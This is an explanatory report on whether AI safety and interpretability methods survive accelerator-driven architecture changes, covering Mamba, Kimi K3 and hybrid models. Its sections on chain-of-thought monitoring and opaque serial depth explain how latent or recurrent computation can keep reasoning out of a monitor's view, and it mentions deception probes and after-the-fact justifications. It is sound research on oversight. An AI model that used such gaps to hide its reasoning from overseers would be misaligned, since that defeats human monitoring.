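# Whether alignment and interpretability methods survive changes of neural architecture driven by accelerators

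## What do safety methods read and change inside a network?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. What it computes depends on its architecture, the fixed design of its operations and their connections, and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all well-known models use some version of the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Developers train and run them on accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that are built for the arithmetic of neural networks.

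Accelerators run some architectures much faster than others, largely because architectures differ in how much arithmetic they do per byte moved from memory. The transformer has been changing partly for that reason. Large open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, now commonly use mixture-of-experts layers, and several of the largest have replaced most of their attention layers with recurrent ones. Developers of the leading closed models disclose little about their designs, so public knowledge of current architectures depends on the open-weight models.

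Safety researchers have developed many methods for finding out what a model computes and for changing how it behaves, mostly by working on plain transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal computations, and reports that its methods too were developed mostly on plain transformers. Each method depends on some object in the network, such as a vector that an outside program can record at every word. A new architecture may keep, alter or remove that object. Whether the methods survive therefore depends largely on which of these objects are left in place by the changes that hardware encourages.

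### One token's path through a transformer

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose it has received "The capital of France is" and must continue, and follow the last token, "is". The model first looks up the token's embedding, a learned vector several thousand numbers long. This vector begins the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, write the step as

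hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the vector on entering layer l and Fₗ is whatever that layer computes. Because layers only add, the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus the sum of everything written so far. Barez and colleagues treat this bookkeeping as central to their field, since it lets a researcher split a model's computation into contributions from individual parts.

A transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. It consists of many attention heads working side by side, and each head multiplies the residual vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head then compares the query of "is" with the key of every token up to that point and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

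aₜₛ = softmax(qₜ · kₛ / √m)

Here t is the current token, s runs over the tokens so far, and m is the length of the query vector. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream. A head that gives most of its weight to "France" copies information about France to the current token's position, where the model uses it. The head uses the same keys and values again for later tokens, so the software stores them in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text.

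The second part, the feed-forward layer, works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to its original size. Researchers have traced a good deal of factual recall to these layers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix U to get one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, probably "Paris", appends it to the text and runs the network again.

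The newer designs replace parts of this path. A recurrent layer stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size recurrent state, which it overwrites at each token, instead of in a KV cache. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

### Methods that need a vector for each token

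The simplest method is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it runs. To build a probe for deception, a researcher collects texts labeled "honest" or "deceptive", records the activations hₗ at some layer l for each text, and fits ŷ = g(W hₗ + b), where W and b are the probe's own weights and g converts the result into the prediction ŷ. The developer can then run the probe on live traffic with almost no extra computation.

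A lens applies the model's own output step to the vectors at an intermediate layer. The logit lens computes U hₗ, which gives the tokens that the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer (the formulas here leave out a normalisation step). Its predictions at early layers are often unclear, partly because the vectors are not yet in the form that U needs. The tuned lens corrects for this by adding a matrix and offset for each layer, U(Aₗ hₗ + bₗ), which a researcher fits to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. Lenses depend on the architecture slightly more than probes do. According to Paulo and colleagues, the tuned lens depends conceptually on one feature, pre-norm residual blocks, in which each block normalises its input and then adds its output to an otherwise unchanged stream. The original 2017 transformer normalised after the addition,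 and it is unclear whether the idea behind the lens applies to that design.

Steering vectors change behaviour as well as reading it. A researcher runs the model on pairs of examples that do and do not show some behaviour, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

v = mean(hₗ with the behaviour) − mean(hₗ without it)

Adding α·v to the residual stream while the model generates text should strengthen the behaviour if α is positive and weaken it if α is negative. Barez and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that abandons sound advice as soon as the patient objects. In one set of examples the chatbot keeps its assessment under pressure, and in the other it gives in. The difference between the model's activations on the two sets gives a direction that makes the chatbot firmer.

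Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, so a list of active neurons explains little. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address this by approximating an activation h as a sum of a few features, ideally with one meaning each. An SAE computes f = ReLU(E h + b), a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as D f + c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the rebuilt vector close to h while keeping few features active. This takes a very large number of activations, all from the same place in the same network.

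Each of these formulas uses a vector at a known token and a known depth, and none has a term for attention, a KV cache or a feed-forward layer. The same formula therefore applies however the layers below produced the vector, although the result may depend a good deal on how they did.

### Methods that need particular parts

Attention-pattern analysis is less portable. Researchers examine the weights aₜₛ to see which earlier tokens a head draws on. The standard success is the induction head, which works with a head in an earlier layer to continue repeated sequences. Given A B … A, the earlier head marks B with the information that A came before it, and the induction head then attends from the second A to B and copies B. The weights show this clearly. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns, based on earlier studies, that the weights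 can also mislead researchers. A recurrent layer doesn't ordinarily compute such weights, so researchers must derive them before they can analyze a pattern.

Circuit analysis looks for the mechanism behind a behaviour. A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a task, and researchers identify it by intervening on the network. They can ablate a component, replacing its output with zero or an average, and check whether the behaviour breaks. They can also use patching. In the France example, they would run the prompt normally and save every component's output, then run it again with noise added to the embedding of "France", so that the model no longer answers "Paris". They would then repeat the noisy run, restoring one component's saved output each time. If restoring a feed-forward layer's output brings "Paris" back, that layer carries part of the fact.

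The additive residual stream makes this convenient, since one can remove or replace a single term of the sum. But Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, because heads, like neurons, mix several functions, and some representations seem to spread over multiple layers. So even in transformers, the architecture's components are usable but imperfect units of analysis. New designs add other complications. In an MoE model, for example, a patch can change which experts run in later layers.

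### Methods that need outputs

Alignment training mostly ignores the interior. Developers use preference training and reinforcement learning to make a model helpful and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. Both need the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x. A model that writes one token at a time supplies it directly:

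log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Every term is computed from the logits, whatever kind of layer produced them. Problems arise with models that do not generate text in order. A text diffusion model fills in many positions at once and revises them over several rounds, and its developers can generally only estimate the probability of the finished answer.

The last method reads the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many current models write before they answer or act. A monitor checks this text for signs of misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning text.

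Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and on hard enough tasks they have to. The second reason depends on the architecture. During one run of a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, never back down. A result from a high layer can reach a low layer only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it in again, so reasoning that takes more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out must pass through the text. People may still be unable to understand that text, but Korbak and colleagues argue that a model trained on human writing will tend to use words roughly as people do.

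Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify this argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step such as a written token. For a transformer with L layers, vectors of width d and a text of T tokens, this depth grows as L × (log T + log d). The logarithms arise because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds.

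*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) approximates the opaque serial depth of a standard transformer as L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ T + 17), where L is the number of layers, d is the width and T is the text length in tokens. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 5,160 steps, and doubling the text adds only 60. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input without writing a token, so each round adds the full depth again. A thousand rounds take the same model past five million steps.

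Recurrence also lengthens the hidden path, because opaque computation can run along the text as well as up the layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a bound for recurrent networks that grows as (L + T) × log d, which is linear in T rather than logarithmic. The bound probably overstates the serial depth of recent recurrent designs such as Mamba and RWKV. They use only updates that an accelerator can compute in parallel across the text, and parallel computation does not count as serial depth.

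Monitoring can fail for reasons other than architecture. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring. The first is that written reasoning exists and is necessary for complex work, and a move away from text breaks this condition. Another is that the text reflects the actual computation, which a plain transformer can fail to meet by writing a justification after the fact.

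If models stopped writing out their reasoning, their internal vectors would remain. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) lists probes, the logit lens and decoders trained alongside the model as the remaining ways to inspect latent reasoning, but says it is unclear whether these methods recover the information a monitor gets from explicit reasoning.

| Method | Object it needs | Design change that would remove the object |
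|---|---|---|
| Probe | A vector for each token at a known layer | Layers that hold no separate vector for each token |
| Logit lens, tuned lens | The same vector, in a stream that runs on to the output | Blocks that overwrite the stream instead of adding to it |
| Steering vector | The same vector, open to changes while the model runs | Layers that hold no separate vector for each token |
| Sparse autoencoder | Very many such vectors from one place in the network | Layers that hold no separate vector for each token |
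| Attention-pattern analysis | Explicit attention weights between tokens | Recurrent layers in place of attention |
| Circuit analysis | Separable components that a researcher can ablate or patch | Fusing the components into one inseparable operation |
| Preference training, reinforcement learning | The probability of an output | Generation out of order, as in text diffusion, which leaves only an estimate |
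| Monitoring of written reasoning | Reasoning that has to pass through text | Latent reasoning |

### What counts as transfer

A method can transfer to a new architecture unchanged, transfer after adaptation, or have no working counterpart there. It transfers unchanged if the same recipe works, even if researchers have to fit a new probe on the new model's activations, since they refit probes for every new transformer too. It transfers after adaptation if someone has to apply it to a different object, as Paulo and colleagues did when they computed steering vectors from a network's recurrent state as well as from its residual stream. It has no working counterpart if the object it needs is missing and nobody has found a substitute, so one good paper can change this classification.

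A separate approach is to move a finished tool from one model to another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used a map between residual streams to transfer a direction that controls refusal, along with two read-out tools, from one model to others. They fitted the map on unlabelled prompts and tested 110 pairs of models. How much carried over depended on which prompts they used to fit the map. This approach can save labelling work, but the method for building the tool must first have worked on at least one model, and both models need a residual stream.

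A method can also run without errors and give wrong answers. A probe may reach high accuracy on information that the model never uses, or on something that merely correlates with the property of interest. An SAE may reconstruct activations accurately in a way that is unrelated to the model's own computation. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector that has stopped working raises no error. Years of results on familiar transformers give researchers some sense of when to be suspicious. They have much less experience with a new design, so they need to support a good accuracy figure there with interventions and a baseline such as a random direction.

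Interpretability findings can fail to carry over after even a modest change to the transformer. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the KV cache. Researchers can still test the heads one at a time. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) did this and found that the most influential single head flipped the decision in 43 to 63 percent of cases in models with standard attention, but in 20 percent in models with grouped queries. The models presumably differ in other ways too, so the sharing may not account for the whole gap. Most published circuit work comes from models with standard attention, and a researcher who relied on it to predict how much one head would matter in the grouped-query models would have been wrong.

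## How do accelerators decide which architectures get used?

Developers adopted grouped-query attention mainly because accelerators generate text faster when the KV cache is small. Chips have influenced the design of AI systems in this way for decades. Hooker (2020) named this pattern in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

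Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which works out how each weight should change during training. But they ran them on CPUs, general-purpose processors that fetch data through a narrow channel and carry out instructions mostly one at a time. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which need many simple operations at once. GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for graphics, are good at this, and deep networks became widely used only after researchers began to train them on GPUs in the 2000s. Hooker compares two projects to show the difference. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores for a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

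Hooker argues that specialised chips have made unusual ideas more expensive to try. Her example is capsule networks, an image recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects and with how the parts of an object fit together. Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported in 2019 that their operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Chip designers have little reason to fix this. By the figures Hooker cites, a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it pays off only if customers keep needing it for more than three years. Demand was much more likely to last that long for matrix multiplication than for capsule networks.

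Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind described a feedback loop between chips and methods in October 2025 on the blog Computer Architecture Today. Chips do matrix multiplication very fast, so researchers recast their problems as matrix multiplication and benefit from years of work on chips and compilers. These methods then dominate, and manufacturers build the next chips for them. Other methods attract few users because they lack suitable hardware, so manufacturers don't build chips for them.

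The same post sets out the case against calling this a lottery. Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that the methods which scale best with computing power eventually prevail. Deep learning has scaled very well, so perhaps it succeeded on merit. A common platform also has benefits, since an improvement to it helps everyone and ideas compete under similar conditions.

Both claims are hard to test. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how a failed idea would have done on different hardware. Sutton's argument is also weaker than it seems, because researchers mostly measure how well a method scales on chips designed for matrix multiplication. Still, there is good reason to expect matrix multiplication to do well on almost any modern chip. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, so the chip can use each number many times after fetching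 it. This reuse helps because moving data often limits performance or efficiency. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) reports that it can use more energy than arithmetic in many current workloads.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic intensity measures this reuse. It is the number of arithmetic operations done per byte moved from memory. The roofline model uses it to estimate the highest speed a chip can reach on a given piece of code:

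speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph of speed against intensity (operations per byte moved to or from memory), which rises in a straight line and then goes flat. Memory limits speed on the slope, and arithmetic limits it on the flat part. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the point where the line flattens at about 295 operations per byte for 16-bit matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used GPU. This value differs between chips, but many operations in text generation have at most a fortieth of that intensity, so the exact value matters little here.

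Consider a single weight matrix with d rows and d columns, stored at two bytes per number. Multiplying it by the vectors of n tokens takes about 2nd² operations. The chip has to read the matrix, which is 2d² bytes, and to read and write the vectors, which is another 4nd bytes. So

arithmetic intensity = nd / (d + 2n)

With d = 8,192, the intensity is about 1 for a single token, passes 295 at roughly 320 tokens, and reaches about 2,700 at 8,192 tokens.

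During training the whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together, and its arithmetic speed is the main limit. When a model generates text, it has to finish each token before starting the next. For a single conversation, the chip therefore processes one token at a time and reads each weight from memory to do just two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. This uses about a third of one percent of an H100's arithmetic capacity. Reading the user's prompt, a stage called prefill, is more like training because all the tokens are available from the start. Xu and colleagues describe prefill as limited by computation and token-by-token generation as limited by memory bandwidth.

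Companies that serve models partly avoid this by handling many conversations at once. If 320 users each need one token, the chip can read the weights once and use them for everyone. This doesn't work for the KV cache, because each conversation has its own keys and values. In standard attention, the chip does about one operation per byte of cache, however many users there are. With grouped-query attention, a model that has 56 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values does about seven operations per byte, still far below 295.

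### What a long text costs in memory

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the dimensions of recent open-weight models, from which we can calculate the size of the cache. One entry, released in October 2026 for coding and tool use, is a dense model with 33 billion parameters (it has no mixture-of-experts layers, so every token uses all the weights). It has 52 layers of grouped-query attention, each with 56 query heads and 8 key-value heads, as in the example above. Each layer stores 4 KiB per token, so the model stores 208 KiB per token. At the maximum length of 524,288 tokens, one conversation fills 104 GiB. The weights take about 61 GiB at two bytes each, so the cache for a single long conversation is larger than the model, and the chip has to read the whole cache to produce each further token.

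Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 85 times as many, but it stores only 27 KiB per token, or 13.5 GiB at the same length. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's published description, lists 93 layers. Of these, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention with a recurrent state, and the other 24 use multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values.

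The recurrent state adds a fixed amount to this. Each recurrent layer has 96 heads, and each head keeps a 128 × 128 table of numbers, according to SGLang's *Kimi K3*, an explanation of the model by the developers of a program for serving it. At four bytes per number, each table takes 64 KiB, so the state for all 69 recurrent layers takes 69 × 96 × 64 KiB, or 414 MiB. This agrees with LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), which gives about 54 MB on each of eight GPUs.

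| Design | Cache per token | Cache at 524,288 tokens | Fixed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 33B model, 52 grouped-query layers | 208 KiB | 104 GiB | none |
| Kimi K3 as built, 24 latent-attention and 69 recurrent layers | 27 KiB | 13.5 GiB | 414 MiB |
| Kimi K3 with latent attention in all 93 layers | 105 KiB | 52 GiB | none |
| Kimi K3 with standard attention in all 93 layers | 4,464 KiB | 2,232 GiB | none |

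The last two rows are hypothetical designs, calculated from SGLang's per-layer sizes. They show that compressing the keys and values saves much more memory than the recurrent layers do, although the recurrent layers then cut what remains by almost three quarters. The recurrent layers take up 414 MiB, which is as much as latent attention in the same 69 layers would store for about 5,500 tokens, so they save memory on longer texts but use more on shorter ones.

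These totals also assume that the software can divide the cache among chips, which it could not do at first. Serving software usually splits attention across GPUs by giving each GPU some of the heads. Latent attention has only one compressed set of keys and values for all its heads, so each of eight GPUs has to keep a full copy, and 13.5 GiB becomes 108 GiB across the server. The 33B model has eight sets and can put one on each GPU, so it would need about the same total. LMSYS later divided the cache by token position instead, which let the same eight GPUs hold about 7.9 times as much text.

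A head with a fixed-size state writes everything into one table, whereas a KV cache keeps separate entries. If the model stores two facts under similar keys, reading one also retrieves part of the other. Better software cannot remove this interference, because only keys at right angles to each other avoid it, and a 128-dimensional space has room for at most 128 such keys. So attention has at least one advantage that doesn't come from the hardware lottery, and Kimi K3 keeps attention in about a quarter of its layers.

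### FlashAttention

An accelerator has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. A simple attention program compares every query with every key and writes the table of scores to main memory. It reads the table back to apply the softmax, writes the result, and reads that back to average the values. For 16,384 tokens, the table takes 512 MiB for each head in each layer. Moving these tables takes most of the running time.

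FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022, computes the same result without ever storing the full table. It loads the keys and values in blocks small enough for the on-chip memory. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, and the program has seen only some of them. So for each query it keeps the largest score so far, m, the sum of the exponentials so far, ℓ, and the weighted sum of the values so far, o. When a block arrives with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, it updates all three:

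m′ = max(m, largest sⱼ)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ

After the last block, the head's output is o / ℓ, which equals the output of ordinary attention apart from rounding. The amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the text's length, but traffic to main memory falls a great deal. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) cites FlashAttention as a technique that arose from the memory access patterns of GPUs and TPUs.

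This made the transformer harder to displace, because a new architecture now has to run faster than a highly tuned program, not just require less computation in theory. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced the state-space model Mamba-2 and timed its core layer against FlashAttention-2, a later version of that program. The two were equally fast at about 2,000 tokens, and Mamba-2's layer was six times as fast at 16,000. On shorter texts, attention was still faster than Mamba-2's layer, even though attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length and Mamba-2's grows only in proportion to it. Engineers had put so much work into attention because nearly every large model used it, so the same feedback loop exists in software.

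Serving software is also built around attention. Many conversations begin with the same instructions, and a server can store the keys and values for those instructions once and share them, because they never change. A recurrent state changes at every token, and the server can't recover an earlier state from a later one. LMSYS therefore had to rebuild this sharing around saved copies of the state. It had this working on the day Kimi K3 came out, with help from Moonshot AI and NVIDIA. A small research group with a new kind of layer would probably not get that help.

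### How Mamba changed to fit the chips

The state-space models called Mamba show an architecture changing under these pressures, because much the same group of researchers redesigned it twice and explained why. In the form that Mamba-2 uses, one head of a state-space layer computes

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜᵀ Cₜ

Here xₜ is the head's input at token t, a vector of P numbers, and yₜ is its output. The recurrent state Sₜ is a table with N rows and P columns. The number αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state remains. The vector Bₜ determines which rows of the state receive the input, and Cₜ which rows the output draws on. The step size Δₜ affects both terms, since αₜ = exp(Δₜ A) for a negative number A. A larger Δₜ makes the layer write the current token more strongly and forget earlier ones faster.

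Older state-space models used the same α, B and C at every token. Their output was therefore a convolution, a sum over earlier inputs with fixed weights, which an accelerator could compute for the whole text in parallel. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, calculates α, B and C from the current token, so the layer can store some words and ignore others. Gu and Dao report that this works much better on language. But because the weights now depend on the text, the output is no longer a convolution, and computing it one token at a time would leave most of the chip idle.

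Mamba avoids this because its update is linear. Two updates in a row, S₁ = a₁S₀ + b₁ and S₂ = a₂S₁ + b₂, combine into one update of the same form:

S₂ = (a₂a₁) S₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

The chip can use a parallel scan, which combines all neighbouring pairs of tokens at once, then pairs of pairs, covering the whole text in a few rounds. Memory traffic is still a problem because the states for all the tokens take up N times as much memory as the inputs. Mamba's software therefore keeps the states in on-chip memory during the scan and writes only the outputs to main memory, much as FlashAttention keeps attention scores on the chip.

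Even this version trained less efficiently than a transformer. A scan doesn't use a chip's matrix multiplication units, which are what modern accelerators specialise in. Mamba-2 changed the architecture so that it could use them. Writing out the recurrence in full gives

yₜ = Σₛ (αₜ αₜ₋₁ ⋯ αₛ₊₁) Δₛ (Cₜ · Bₛ) xₛ

where s runs over the tokens up to t. This looks a lot like attention. Cₜ acts as a query, Bₛ as a key and xₛ as a value, and a product of decay factors takes the place of the softmax. The chip can compute all the products Cₜ · Bₛ in one matrix multiplication and then multiply the resulting table by a second table that holds the decay factors.

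This simple form needs a single decay factor for each head. In the original Mamba, every row of the state decayed at its own rate and would need its own table of decay factors. Dao and Gu gave all the rows the same rate. They then split the text into chunks, used the attention-like form inside each chunk, and passed the recurrent state from one chunk to the next. The total work still grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The new program ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan and allowed a state eight times as large with little slowdown.

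Dao and Gu say that the change from Mamba to Mamba-2 slightly reduces what the layer can express, but they found that Mamba-2 made better predictions than Mamba after the same training time. Lahoti and colleagues, who include both Dao and Gu, later wrote that Mamba-2 performs worse than Mamba when the two need the same resources to run. Both statements can be true because a faster program lets developers train a larger state or train for longer, which can make up for a weaker layer when training time is limited.

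To simplify the model, both versions of Mamba had also dropped the complex numbers that some earlier state-space models used. Their decay factors are real numbers between 0 and 1, which can shrink a state but cannot rotate it or change its sign. They therefore have trouble with tasks as simple as telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, which requires a state that flips at each 1. A small LSTM, an older type of recurrent network that is much harder to train in parallel, can do this with one layer.

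Lahoti and colleagues designed Mamba-3 mainly for running models rather than training them. They calculate that Mamba does about 2.5 operations per byte when it generates text, because the chip has to fetch the whole state for each token but does little arithmetic on it. This is less than one percent of what an H100 could do in the time it takes to fetch a byte. To do more arithmetic each time the state is fetched, they replace the vectors Bₜ, xₜ and Cₜ with matrices that have R columns, so that each update writes R inputs into the state and reads R outputs from it. The state stays the same size. For a typical head with N = 128 and P = 64, their formulas give about 2.4 operations per byte for the ordinary version and 7.3 for R = 4. Memory access still limits the speed, so the extra arithmetic takes almost no extra time.

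Mamba-3 also brings back rotation, which takes little extra computation because the software can apply it to Bₜ and Cₜ instead of to the state. With rotation, Mamba-3 almost perfectly solved arithmetic tasks on which Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. Among models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the version with R = 4 scored 1.9 percentage points higher than Mamba-2 on an average of language tasks and 2.2 points higher than a transformer. It predicted text as well as Mamba-2 with half the state size, but its training code runs about half as fast as the ordinary version's. These models are small by current standards, and the ranking could change at larger sizes.

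This history partly supports Hooker. The researchers gave up expressive power because matrix multiplication made training fast, and they recovered some of it once the cost of running models became a bigger concern. Which version looked best depended on whether they were trying to reduce the cost of training models or of running them. But both redesigns improved measured quality for a given budget, so designing for the chips did not simply mean choosing worse ideas.

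Mamba's redesigns changed the inside of the recurrent layer but kept the residual stream, so probes, lenses and steering vectors can still use it. Mamba-3 follows the layout of Meta's Llama transformers, alternating recurrent layers with feed-forward layers and normalising the input to each. The recurrent state and its update rule changed from version to version, so a safety tool that reads the state would have to change too.

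Kimi K3's recurrent layers have since returned to separate decay rates for the rows of the state, but they still use matrix multiplication. The software makes this possible by splitting each product of decay factors into two parts and multiplying one into the queries and the other, a reciprocal, into the keys. If a row decays very quickly, the reciprocal becomes too large for the chip's number format. According to SGLang, Moonshot AI dealt with this by limiting the decay so that every row keeps at least 0.67 percent of its content at each step. The limit lets the whole computation within a chunk run on the matrix multiplication units. This doesn't help during generation, when these layers do about seven operations for every eight bytes moved, according to an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The ratio is low partly because the state uses four-byte numbers and the chip has to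 both read and write it at every token.

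## Is hardware keeping the transformer in place or replacing it?

Kimi K3, which has 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers, is the strongest single piece of evidence that the transformer is being replaced. The newsletter codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 580 models, with a score of 57.1. The next-highest-scoring open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1 and has attention in all 78 layers. K3 has almost four times as many parameters, so the difference in scores is weak evidence of which kind of layer is better. But K3 shows that a model with mostly recurrent layers can perform close to the leading closed models, whose architectures are undisclosed.

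### A count of the models released in 2026

Raschka's gallery, which covers mostly open-weight models, has 93 entries dated 2026, the latest from 23 November. The table below sorts them by how their layers pass information between tokens. Hybrids use recurrence or short convolutions (fixed-length sums over the last few tokens) instead of attention in some layers. All other models use attention in every layer, and they count as sparse or compressed if any layer attends to a selection of the earlier tokens or to shortened summaries of them. The rest are local if any layer attends only to a window of recent tokens, and full otherwise. Adapted versions of earlier models count separately.

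| Type | January to June | July to November | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with recurrent layers | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Hybrid with convolutions | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Attention in every layer, some sparse or compressed | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Attention in every layer, some local | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Full attention in every layer | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| All | 45 | 48 | 93 |

Every entry uses attention. In the recurrent hybrids, between an eighth and about a quarter of the token-mixing layers are attention layers. But the number of entries with full attention in every layer, the design on which researchers developed most safety methods, fell from 14 of 45 to 5 of 48 within the year, and those five models all have 33 billion parameters or fewer. Of the thirteen entries with a trillion parameters or more, five are recurrent hybrids, five have sparse or local attention, and three have full attention. All three come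 from Moonshot AI's K2 line, which K3 has since succeeded.

Recurrent hybrids have risen a little less steeply than it appears. Five of the 16 later hybrids are retrained or adapted copies of a design already in the gallery, and excluding these copies lowers the hybrids' share from a third to about a quarter. The gallery is also one person's selection, in which little-used models count as much as popular ones.

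### The delta rule

The recurrent layers in these models come from a few families. NVIDIA's Nemotron models use Mamba-2, and recent Qwen models use Gated DeltaNet. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and the Ling 3.0 models use Kimi Delta Attention, which builds on Gated DeltaNet.

Plain linear attention stores each fact by adding a table kₜvₜᵀ to the recurrent state, where kₜ is the token's key and vₜ its value. Suppose a program sets x to 5 and later to 7. The head writes both values under nearly the same key, so a later query about x returns the sum of the two. The delta rule avoids this by removing the old value before it writes the new one. In Kimi Delta Attention, one head computes

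S′ₜ = Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁

Sₜ = S′ₜ + βₜ kₜ (vₜ − S′ₜᵀkₜ)ᵀ

and reads the state with oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ, where qₜ is the query. Here αₜ is a list of 128 numbers between 0 and 1, and Diag(αₜ) multiplies each row of the state by its own number, so that some rows fade faster than others. S′ₜᵀkₜ is the value that the faded state returns for the new key. The head writes only the difference between this and the value it should return. The number βₜ sets how much of the difference it writes. Since the key has length one, reading the same key straight afterwards gives

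Sₜᵀkₜ = (1 − βₜ) × old value + βₜ × new value

With βₜ = 1, a query about x returns 7.

The rule works less well for keys that overlap without being equal. Suppose two keys have a dot product of 0.6, with no fading and βₜ = 1. After the head has stored v₁ and then v₂, the second key returns exactly v₂, whereas plain linear attention would return v₂ + 0.6v₁. But the first key now returns 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂, so the older value is weakened and mixed with the newer one. This is one reason the hybrids keep some attention layers.

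Gated DeltaNet uses the same delta rule as Kimi Delta Attention but fades its whole state at a single rate. According to codepointer, Moonshot AI compared the two on three artificial tasks: reversing a sequence, recalling the value that belongs to a key, and tracking a stack of items. Kimi Delta Attention did at least as well at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and on the first two tasks it reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps. Mamba-2, which fades its state but has no delta rule, scored zero on all three tasks by 1,024 tokens. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that Kimi Delta Attention's separate rates apply only to forgetting, and that a single number, βₜ, still controls the whole correction.

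Chips influenced this layer too. It belongs to a family of layers that multiply the state by D − abᵀ, where D holds the fading rates and a and b can be any two vectors. Moonshot AI built both vectors from the key, which removes some matrix multiplications and makes the operation about twice as efficient as the general version. Its software also handles 16 tokens at a time, so that the chip's matrix units can do most of the arithmetic. On an H100, these units are about 15 times as fast as the general-purpose cores. A text of a million tokens takes 62,500 consecutive updates this way instead of a million. Like Mamba-2, this alternative to attention became practical by being reformulated as matrix multiplication. Accelerators seem to lock in matrix multiplication more firmly than they do attention.

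The result holds on long texts, at least on one test. On BrowseComp, which asks a model to find information on the web, K3 scored 91.2 when the software shortened its context after 300,000 tokens and 90.4 when the context could grow to a million. Nobody has published results on the same test for a version of K3 with attention in every layer, so it is unclear whether the recurrent layers lower its score.

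### Why MiniMax went back to attention

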